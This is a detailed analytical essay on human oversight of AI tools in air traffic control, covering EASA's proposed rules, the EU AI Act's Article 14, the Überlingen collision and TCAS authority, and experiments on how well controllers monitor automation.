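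The proposal addresses failures through a risk assessment before approval and monitoring in service. The assessment has to cover hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary breakdowns. Organizations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can trace. The proposal also rules out learning during operations, so a system changes only through documented updates. This helps with oversight because a controller's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses stays valid until the next update, and the center can tell her when one arrives.

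The European Cockpit Association pointed out to Halldale that an AI system at the limits of the conditions it was designed for may stop answering, or may offer a made-up solution without any warning to the user. A controller would probably notice if the system stopped answering, but a made-up turn looks like any other suggested turn on her screen. She needs to recognize such an error within minutes, whereas monitoring in service can reveal a pattern of them over weeks.

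EASA treats over-reliance less precisely, though it acknowledges that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an EASA slide presentation that invites comments on the proposal, includes the objective that a Level 2 system must pose no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behavior or manipulating the user. That would exclude a display designed to push controllers to accept its advice. It does not cover the ordinary case in which a controller, without being manipulated, gradually stops checking a tool that has been right for months.

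### The human-factors objectives in Issue 02

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is more specific about what the controller should see and be able to do. It groups its human-factors objectives under operational explainability, human-AI teaming, interface style, error management and failure management. EASA describes these objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance. However, it can apply them to a particular certification project through that project's documents, so a developer may encounter them before any general rule exists.

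Under operational explainability, the developer decides which outputs need an explanation and when it should appear, given how urgent the situation is. The explanation should indicate how reliable the output is. Operational explainability is the most useful of the five groups for judging a clearance, but explanations take time to read. If each takes five seconds, a controller handling 240 clearances an hour would spend 20 minutes of that hour reading them. An explanation has to save more checking time than it takes to read, and a reliability figure that lets the controller skip checking most clearances may be more useful than any amount of reasoning on the screen.

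The teaming objectives deal with shared situation awareness. The system should support a common picture of the traffic, request a cross-check from the controller where procedures call for one, and respond sensibly when she rejects a proposal. Rejecting a proposed turn leaves the underlying conflict unresolved, so a mistaken override does less harm if the tool shows the conflict again with another solution than if it treats the matter as closed.

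Interface objectives, such as those on spoken commands, affect how fast a controller can act. Error management objectives mostly cover the user's own mistakes, which the design should make less likely, tolerate and help her detect. When the AI makes the mistake, she depends more on the other groups of objectives.

Under failure management, the system should diagnose its failure, show the relevant information, propose a solution and help carry it out. Of the five groups, this one comes closest to dealing with the traffic a controller takes back. It works best for failures the system can recognize, such as a lost data feed. If the AI gives a wrong output with high confidence, it detects no failure to diagnose. Even when the system clearly reports a failure, the message does not give the controller the positions, levels and intentions of a dozen aircraft she has not been working.

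The objectives describe abilities that a system should have, but the applicant sets the numerical values. Two developers could both provide timely explanations even if controllers need five seconds to judge a clearance with one design and 30 seconds with the other.

### Remote and delegated oversight

At Level 3, even these objectives lose much of their basis, because nobody works continuously with the system. Proposed Issue 03 therefore provides for remote oversight, by a person who responds to alerts, and delegated oversight, by a technical monitor. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

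Remote oversight partly satisfies Article 14, because a controller oversees the system and can override it. But the article also requires that she be able to monitor the system for unexpected performance and override it in any particular situation. She can do neither if she relies on an alarm to alert her to problems and it doesn't sound.

Oversight delegated to a technical monitor does not seem to count as human oversight, because Article 14 refers to "natural persons". The article accepts measures built into the system as means of ensuring that people can oversee it. A monitor that warns a controller is such a means, but one that replaces her is not, because it leaves no human overseer to support. Article 14 also requires oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and a design review is over by then. Human oversight of the monitor's design, which EASA's Guillaume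 Soudain pointed to for AI systems in general in Aviation Week, therefore does not seem enough.

Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so the Commission could still accept delegated oversight as aviation's own solution. There is a decent safety argument for this, since pilots already follow TCAS without waiting for a controller, and an automated monitor can react within a second and does not tire. The monitor's main weakness is that it may fail in the same situations as the AI. If both receive the same wrong altitude for an aircraft, both will approve the same bad clearance. It would be more accurate to call the monitor a safety barrier and judge it by the errors it catches, because no person has the control that "human oversight" implies while the aircraft are flying.

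Manufacturers have so far been better represented in the debate than air traffic control providers. EASA (2025) put human oversight at Level 3 on the agenda of its AI conference in August 2025, with panelists from Boeing, Rolls-Royce, Airbus, two research institutions and EASA. The list included nobody from an air traffic control provider.

### Functions, documents and measurements

The following table shows how a developer could meet each duty on paper and what a test of that duty would measure. The middle column is a minimal reading, and an authority could ask for more.

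| Duty | What could satisfy it | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor (Article 14) | A manual, training and a status display | Share of faults that controllers notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | A training course | Share of faulty clearances they let stand |
| Interpret outputs (Article 14) | An explanation on the screen | How often and how fast they judge a clearance correctly |
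| Disregard, override or reverse (Article 14) | A cancel function | Time from a faulty clearance to a safe flight path |
| Stop in a safe state (Article 14) | A stop function and a defined safe state | How long traffic stays separated after the stop |
| Manage failures (Issue 02) | A diagnosis and a proposed solution | Losses of separation after controllers take over |
| Monitor performance in service (NPA 2025-07) | Measurable indicators and records | The indicators themselves |

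Only the last duty explicitly requires measurement, and there EASA mainly describes measuring the AI's performance. Its September paper is also more specific about checking the AI than about checking human oversight. EASA asks for verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring for AI assurance, while for human oversight it asks for "a clear and workable human role". Its list of things to monitor after deployment includes degrading performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and incidents. It does not include the loss of skill among controllers who no longer separate traffic by hand, although this could also degrade the combined system.

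According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would let a developer claim a "net safety benefit" if an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, and would then lower the required assurance by one level, within limits. To demonstrate this for a controller's tool, the developer would have to study the tool and the controller together. Proposed Issue 03 also allows shadow operations, in which a system runs alongside real traffic to gather data. These can show how good the AI's clearances would have been, but they reveal little about the override, because the controller does not have to stop a clearance that never reaches an aircraft.

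Developers could measure how reliably controllers override faulty clearances. Suppose EASA wanted evidence that controllers miss fewer than one in 20. A developer could insert n faulty clearances into simulated traffic and count the misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of catching all n would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Twelve controllers who each faced five faults and missed none would provide roughly that much evidence. To support a limit of one in 100, the test would need 299 faults without a miss.

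Results from the same controller in such a test would not be fully independent, so the real number should be higher. Controllers who meet five faults in an afternoon are also more alert than those who meet one in a year, so the results would look better than they would in normal work. Even with this bias, the test could identify a bad design, which checking the specification for a cancel button cannot do.

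### Oversight that exists on paper

Some legal scholars think such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green would put the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before an agency adopted the algorithm.

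In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a related mistake, the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the best known of which appeared in a 1951 American report on air traffic control. Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness and assume the combined system will have the strengths of both. A combined system also has its own problems, such as handovers and lapses of attention. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide what the human is there to do, whether that is correcting errors or taking the blame, and then regulate the whole system so that person can do it.

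*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, makes a similar criticism of how organizations comply with Article 14. It says they treat the oversight requirement as met once they have validated a model, installed a dashboard and written a playbook. For AI agents, it argues, they should have to provide evidence for each action. This is one person's opinion, but the problem it describes also applies to a tool that issues clearances all day. Evidence for each action would not solve the problem alone. A log can show that a clearance was on the controller's screen for 12 seconds, but not whether she checked it or spent that time talking to another pilot.

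Green's argument applies only partly to air traffic control. He wrote about government decisions, where the person reviewing a case may never learn whether the algorithm was right. Controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft stay apart. They are also licensed, train in simulators and work in an industry that investigates its accidents. Aviation is therefore unusually well placed to find out whether controllers can supervise automation effectively. Green's point about legitimacy applies more easily, because an authority that accepts a supervising controller as a safeguard without testing that role gives the system legitimacy without evidence that the safeguard works.

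EASA's September paper acknowledges that a human in the loop is "not enough" and says a workable role includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Recovery is a welcome addition because Article 14 does not name it. The agency also wants authorities to ask whether the role is realistic and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. Crootof, Kaminski and Price would want a regulator to ask these questions. But EASA offered them as possible lines of enquiry for early discussions, and an applicant can answer a question about realism with just a well-written description.

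The same paper, however, gives organizations an incentive to claim that their staff check everything. For AI tools that approved aviation organizations use in their work, EASA suggests that no qualification may be necessary if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should qualify at a level that fits the risk. The principle is sensible, and it may never extend to a system that issues clearances. But a center that claimed full verification in a busy sector would avoid having to prove the tool reliable, and the controller's nominal check would replace that proof. EASA could prevent this by accepting human verification only where a trial has shown that people have time to check the output and find the errors when they do.

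## The Überlingen collision and the rule that followed it

Aviation has already had to settle who prevails when a controller and an automated system give opposite instructions. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had instructed the Tupolev to descend, and seconds later its pilots received a command to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

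### One controller at two desks

Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. Two were on the night shift, and at about 21:15 UTC one went to rest in a lounge, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other was now both planning and tactical controller for the whole Zurich area and had some of the supervisor's duties. When a delayed Airbus arrived for Friedrichshafen, he also became its approach controller, working from a second desk with its own frequency and a map at a different scale. He rolled his chair back and forth between the desks.

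Technicians were rearranging the center's sectors that night and had put the radar into a fallback mode. This raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 nautical miles and disabled the visual short-term conflict alert. The controller remembered the higher minimum but did not know the alert was off, because nothing on his screen showed it. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighboring centers, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

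The visual alert normally appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft at the same level would come within 6.5 miles of each other. The BFU calculated that it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were watching the same aircraft, did receive an alert and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The main telephone system was working again for the last of these calls, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer.

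| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | The conflict alert goes off in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe first tries to phone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment at which an instruction for a normal descent would preserve separation |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet |
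| 21:34:56 | 36 | His message ends; TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
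| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew had been following the Boeing on the TCAS display for more than a minute and expected to have to avoid it. The instructor, who was in command, called for a descent before the controller had finished speaking. When the TCAS command sounded, the pilot flying was already pushing the control column forward. A copilot with no duties on this flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the discussion ended when the controller called a second time.

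The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the TCAS command and 12 seconds later was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The crew did not report the maneuver until 23 seconds after the command, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew was calling him.

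### Two solutions that worked only separately

EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have separated safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

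The controller's instruction made the outcome worse, so it was not an effective override. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first. But he had no way of judging that, because TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground and his radar picture was refreshed only every 12 seconds. The update at 21:35:12 still showed the Boeing within the normal tolerance for its assigned level. The next update, eight seconds before the collision, showed it descending.

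He had also noticed the conflict too late. With no visual alert and no second controller, he could detect it only by looking at the right part of the screen at the right time. The BFU thought one controller could in general have handled three aircraft safely, but not along with everything else he had taken on that night. It named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as immediate causes, and the staffing and the contradictory TCAS rules as systemic ones.

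The missing alert was a backup in 2002 for a controller who was supposed to find conflicts himself, and the BFU argued that air traffic control must work without it. At Level 3A, a controller would depend on such an alert to learn that she is needed. The BFU recommended that workstations show when the alert is unavailable and that the audible warning continue until the controller acknowledges it.

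### Who decides after a TCAS command

Before the accident, pilots had no consistent rule to follow. One document of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, gave them "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. Another warned them against maneuvering contrary to a TCAS command. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such maneuvers but also ranked visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS regardless of the controller's instructions.

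Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory, the official name for a TCAS command, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of the European rule, also requires them to deviate no more than necessary and to return promptly to their clearance afterward. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others directly affected by its maneuver when it leaves its clearance to follow TCAS, or when the pilot reports the advisory. This responsibility for separation is distinct from criminal liability.

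Much of the controller's part of this rule already existed in 2002. ICAO's procedures barred controllers from interfering after a pilot reported responding to TCAS, and suspended their responsibility once the aircraft left its clearance to follow TCAS. These procedures did not help at Zurich because the controller never heard the report. The pilots' duty to follow TCAS matters more, since it applies even when the controller unknowingly gives a contrary instruction. The BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to the ground. Aircraft transponders can now do this, but a center still has to display the information to the controller.

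There are good technical reasons for letting TCAS prevail. According to *ACAS*, a guidance page for controllers on this type of system, TCAS has more accurate altitude data than the radar and reassesses its advisory every second. The BFU argued that even the pilots have no better basis for a decision at that point. A controller whose radar picture is 12 seconds old is working with older and less accurate data than TCAS.

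During an advisory, the controller therefore has less authority than she would have at EASA's Level 3A, where she could still override selected actions. She has no authority over the maneuver, although a pilot still carries it out. Afterward she has to take the aircraft back at altitudes she did not choose. Under the ICAO text in the BFU's report, her responsibility resumes when she acknowledges that the crew has returned to its clearance, or when the crew is still returning and acknowledges a new clearance from her.

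### How often pilots comply

The rule transfers authority to a system that usually depends on a pilot to carry out its commands. Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) analyzed radar data from 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace, and assessed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Their article *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* reports that pilots followed only 38% of these advisories. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the opposite maneuvers alone at 34%.

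The 38% figure makes pilots look worse than they are. In ICAO's standard model, a pilot takes five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who matches the model exactly would therefore narrowly fail a test at eight seconds. The radar data also came only every four seconds, so the exact start of an advisory was uncertain. At 12 seconds the results were markedly better, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

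Pilots responded especially poorly to commands to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30% and that up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction. Airline pilots generally did better than crews on cargo, military and business flights, while the aircraft's country of registration made no significant difference. In 84% of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so no second crew was following TCAS to make up for a poor response.

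Michalski and Drozdowski did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged the maneuver unnecessary. But correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft and incorrect ones reduced it, which is evidence against treating most refusals as harmless. The controller cannot correct these failures because she must not intervene in the maneuver.

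### The case for automatic execution

If TCAS already has priority and pilots often follow its commands badly, the aircraft could carry them out itself. This would remove the pilot's reaction time. For an aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second), saving five seconds would add about 125 feet of vertical distance, or about 250 feet if both aircraft responded automatically. Automation would also prevent most maneuvers in the wrong direction.

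To help crews follow TCAS advisories, Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's control inputs. According to the news site 50 SKY SHADES, the company introduced automated responses partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Such a function might still have failed at Überlingen, because the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to obey the controller in the same second that the TCAS climb command sounded.

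Experimental evidence for executing advisories automatically is favorable but mixed. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but fully in only 68% of runs. Automatic execution increased full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs, where an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Training also helped, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. An airline could therefore get some of the benefit through training and leave the maneuver to its pilots.

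Automatic execution would also carry out a mistaken command faster. At Überlingen, TCAS could in principle have reversed its commands, but its logic required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both were descending at similar rates, so TCAS never reversed them. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have produced enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The case for automation is strongest where tests have covered such situations, including those in which one aircraft obeys TCAS and the other doesn't.

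### A two-minute warning

A controller still has full authority before TCAS intervenes, but she may have little time to use it. Suppose two jets at the same level are flying directly toward each other at 480 knots each. A conflict alert gives two minutes' warning before they come within 5 miles. They close at 16 miles a minute, so they are 37 miles apart when the alert appears and would meet 139 seconds later. The controller decides to have one of them descend 1,000 feet.

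The BFU's report gives times for most of the steps. The last row before the total is based on the assumption that the aircraft builds up its descent rate evenly over 12 seconds and then keeps descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert, decide and begin to act | 12 | Time from the alert to the first phone call in Karlsruhe |
| Speak the clearance | 8 | The Zurich controller's first instruction |
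| Wait for the readback | 7 | His pause before repeating it |
| Reach 1,500 feet a minute | 12 | The Boeing's response after its pilot switched off the autopilot |
| Descend the rest of the 1,000 feet | 34 | Calculation |
| Total | 73 | |

This leaves 47 seconds, or about 12.5 miles. At the normal descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, which the BFU used in its own calculation, the last two steps take 60 seconds instead of 46, and the margin falls to 33 seconds. If the pilot mishears and the controller has to repeat the call, she loses another 15 seconds. *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation*, guidance for controllers, warns about this delay. But a crew may start to descend before reading the clearance back, as the Tupolev's did, which would save up to seven seconds.

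These times are from one night and could be quite different elsewhere. The 12 seconds in Karlsruhe include alerting a supervisor, which a controller handling her own aircraft would not need to do first. But the Karlsruhe controller had been able to see the traffic for several minutes. If an AI system alerts a controller who has been monitoring for a long time, she may have to find out where the aircraft are going, what is below them and which clearances the system has already sent. The monitoring itself may have weakened her awareness of the traffic.

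The BFU does not say how long it takes to rebuild this picture, so the values in the next table are assumptions. They use the faster descent and add the rebuilding time before the controller speaks.

| Time to rebuild the picture | Clearance begins after the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 12 seconds | 1,000 feet of separation with 47 seconds to spare |
| 30 seconds | 42 seconds | 1,000 feet of separation with 17 seconds to spare |
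| 60 seconds | 72 seconds | Only 675 feet of vertical distance when the aircraft are 5 miles apart |
| 90 seconds | 102 seconds | A TCAS command sounds about two seconds after she starts speaking |

The last row follows from the TCAS threshold at cruising altitude, which is 35 seconds before the closest approach, or about 104 seconds after the alert in the head-on example. A controller who needs a minute and a half to understand the situation would therefore still be speaking when her authority over the maneuver ends. Similarly, the Zurich controller finished his instruction just as the TCAS commands sounded in both cockpits.

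An earlier alert would help, but with these component times it has to come at least 73 seconds plus the rebuilding time before separation is lost. If a controller responsible for several sectors needs five minutes to understand one of them, the alert has to come more than six minutes ahead, when the jets are over 100 miles apart. A planning tool may detect some conflicts that early, but it cannot give six minutes' warning of a conflict the AI has just created by clearing one aircraft to climb through the level of another two minutes away.

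Earlier alerts would also be unnecessary more often, because flight paths are harder to predict further ahead, and controllers may learn to dismiss them. A two-minute warning can be enough for someone who has been working the traffic. The BFU believed that the visual alert would have given the Zurich controller ample time. Judging from its figures, he would have had about 50 seconds to notice the conflict and begin a normal descent instruction. He had cleared the Boeing to its level himself and accepted the Tupolev on his frequency. A controller taking over from an AI might not know that either of these things had happened.

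### Where the comparison with AI stops

TCAS is a poor precedent for giving an AI system general priority over controllers. It follows fixed rules, commands only vertical maneuvers, coordinates them between the aircraft, and acts when almost all other protection has failed. Its task is narrow enough for investigators to replay the encounter and confirm that both units worked as designed. A Level 2B or 3A system that manages a sector would choose among headings, speeds and levels for many aircraft, and a learned model may not have rules that investigators can inspect in the same way.

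The controller also has more time to act than TCAS. Five minutes before a possible conflict, she can ask a pilot about the weather ahead or agree on a different level with the neighboring sector. TCAS has neither the time nor the means to do this. The argument for removing her authority in the last 35 seconds is that her radar picture is out of date and her radio link is slow, but both problems matter much less several minutes earlier.

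As at Überlingen, two sources of instructions can each have a workable solution and still cause a collision together. Suppose an AI resolves a conflict by sending one aircraft a data-link instruction to descend, while the controller, who has not seen that message, tells the other by voice to descend. Giving her priority would not help, because each crew has received only one instruction and has no contradiction to resolve. The system would have to show her its pending clearances before she speaks and recalculate them as soon as she intervenes. A realistic trial of a Level 2B system would therefore include cases where the controller overrides the AI's plan for one aircraft while the AI is already moving the other.

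## Experiments on controllers who monitor automation

The time a controller needs to rebuild her picture of the traffic depends on how much of it she kept while the automation was in charge. Much of the research on this dates from the 1990s and early 2000s and concerns free flight, a plan to let pilots and airlines choose their own routes and eventually keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would have watched and stepped in if that failed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), losing authority may affect a controller in similar ways whether it goes to pilots or to automation. If so, the free-flight experiments are directly relevant to Levels 2B and 3A. Another strength of these experiments is that many of the participants were fully qualified controllers.

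### What controllers know about traffic they only watch

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 controllers from the Atlanta en route center re-creations of 14 real errors in which aircraft had come too close. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the loss of separation. Endsley and Rodgers blanked the screen two minutes before the loss and again when it happened, each time giving the controller an empty map of the sector and asking where the aircraft were and what they were doing.

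On average, about 13 aircraft were present and the controllers reported eight. For the aircraft they reported, they gave the correct altitude (within 300 feet) in 60% of cases, the correct heading (within 15 degrees) in 48% and the correct speed (within 10 knots) in 28%. They did much better on the most important question, identifying 86% of the pairs that had lost separation or would lose it within two minutes. Heavier traffic made almost all their other answers worse but did not affect this one. The controllers apparently concentrated on aircraft that might come too close and paid less attention to the details of the others, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

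The 86% probably overstates how well the controllers monitored. Endsley and Rodgers asked directly about separation, so nobody had to notice a problem unprompted. They also did not count pairs that a controller named wrongly, and by the second interruption the aircraft were already too close. The experiment had no comparison group directing the same traffic, so it cannot show how much of the forgetting was due to passive watching.

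The participants also recognized only 23% of the aircraft that were still carrying out a clearance. This result is more worrying for a controller who has to take over. A controller who does not know that a level aircraft has permission to climb may send another aircraft into its path.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, compared monitoring traffic with actively controlling it. Their 16 controllers came from 12 American centers and had been fully qualified for nine years on average. After four practice runs in a fictional sector, each worked four half-hour scenarios, two as an active controller and two as a monitor. An aircraft entered about every two minutes in the light scenarios and every minute in the heavy ones. When monitoring, the controllers watched recorded traffic that an expert had controlled and issued no clearances.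 Six times in each scenario, an experimenter telephoned with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The radar picture stayed on, so controllers could look up the answer, and the response time measured how quickly they found it.

When monitoring heavy traffic, controllers took twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in the other three conditions. They rated their workload lower than when they directed the same amount of traffic, and they picked up the telephone faster, so overwork does not explain the delay. They also recalled fewer aircraft positions afterward. Yet they believed their awareness was as good as when they were in control, and a controller who does not realize she has lost track of the traffic has no reason to ask a colleague for help.

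The loss was only partial, because the monitoring controllers took no longer to answer questions about what the traffic would do next. They also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they had little reason to plan. A controller at Level 2B can intervene in every clearance, so she may stay more involved. Willems and Truitt also cite experiments from 1993 and 1994 in which controllers worked without paper flight strips, the slips on which they note each flight's clearances, with no harm to their memory or thinking. Taking work away from a controller is therefore not always harmful. The harm may come specifically from taking away decisions about where each aircraft goes, but neither line of research isolated that cause.

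### How late a monitor notices a conflict

Noticing a conflict late can endanger aircraft. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman measured how long controllers took to notice conflicts in simulated free-flight traffic. A page of research notes, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, summarizes the experiment and lists 14 certified controllers as participants, but the experiment's abstract lists 18. The participants worked with traffic averaging 11 or 17 aircraft, either as active controllers or as monitors. Active controllers detected conflicts and resolved them with clearances, while monitors only clicked a button when they saw one. The scenarios for both roles used the same traffic with rotated sector boundaries and new call signs, so easier conflicts in one role cannot explain the results.

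The controllers reported conflicts 251 seconds ahead on average when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring did not delay detection in moderate traffic. Nearly all of the difference arose in heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds. A delay that long could use up almost all of a two-minute warning, and two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by 31 nautical miles in that time.

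The share of conflicts that controllers missed altogether rose from 15% in moderate traffic to 65% in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between the two roles. The 65% is therefore evidence about dense free-flight traffic more than about monitoring. It is also a poor forecast for a real control room, because the participants were not used to aircraft without fixed routes and might have improved with practice.

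Willems and Truitt used a different measure and found the same combination of conditions harmful. In both experiments, monitoring had its worst effects in heavy traffic, which is when a provider would most want automation to add capacity. Neither experiment tested the assumption that people watch a machine as they watch pilots. Automation bias could make a controller check reliable software less often than she checks a changing set of crews.

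### When the warning tool is wrong

At Level 3A, an alert is supposed to call controllers, so they would not have to find conflicts unaided. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts. When it worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. One conflict is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that when an aid fails, it can leave experienced controllers worse at detecting a conflict than if they had no aid.

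Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, provide evidence from real operations. They studied losses of separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They used eye tracking to see where controllers looked, and suggest a trade-off between searching for conflicts and examining the ones the tool presents. A controller examining a flagged pair has less time to search the rest of the screen. They present this trade-off as a possible explanation, and a field study of this kind cannot prove what caused a particular incident. However, it avoids the main weakness of simulator studies, which is that the experimenters plant the failures.

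Missing alerts are harder to notice than false ones. In a laboratory task, 96 people supervising several automated displays overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm directs the controller's attention to a pair of aircraft to check, whereas a missed conflict looks like normal traffic.

False alarms do harm more gradually, by taking up controllers' time and leading them to ignore the tool. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 12 experiments for the FAA to estimate how accurate an aid must be to improve performance. The estimate was 65% correct responses, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They then examined the conflict probe used in American en route centers, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It exceeded 65% only if correct responses included every pair of aircraft for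 which it had rightly raised no alert.

This ambiguity matters for any monitor that alerts controllers to an AI's errors. Suppose the AI resolves 100,000 conflicts, 100 of them wrongly. A separate monitor catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct resolutions. The controller receives 95 genuine alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is genuine, although the monitor is right about 99% of all resolutions. To make half of the alerts genuine, the developer would have to reduce the share of correct resolutions that the monitor flags from 1% to less than 0.1%. The first monitor would meet a specification of 99% accuracy, but a controller who worked with it would soon learn that its alerts are usually wrong.

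A controller can also fail to see the alert. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (2025), an eye-tracking study of controllers who missed warnings, links this risk to the greater visual complexity of digital towers, where controllers work from screens.

### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Psychologists call the pattern in these results the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The term means that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Three of the four had also worked on the meta-analysis.

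For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the system from manual to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if a result rises with every step of automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

| Result | Average tau | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
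| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the harm is less certain. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested people who had to resume the task by hand, and 11 measured situation awareness. The analysts also used one-sided tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and then neither the worse performance after a failure nor the loss of awareness would reach the usual 5% threshold. One-sided tests are defensible here because the analysts had predicted the direction from earlier work, but the evidence for harm is weaker than the popularity of the lumberjack image suggests.

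The harm was most likely when automation went from analyzing information to helping select an action. In EASA's scheme, this step lies between Level 1A and Level 1B, well below the levels at which the AI has authority. A controller could therefore start to lose her grasp of the traffic as soon as a tool proposes turns, even if she approves each one. If so, keeping a system at a low level would not by itself protect her ability to recover.

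The meta-analysis included few professional operators, and Wickens and colleagues concede that it lacked studies of them in complex settings because hardly any existed at the time. The 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman was one of the 18 studies, but the analysts scored it as zero on all six measures. Because the experiment received only one score per measure, the average did not reflect the conflict that controllers had detected better manually.

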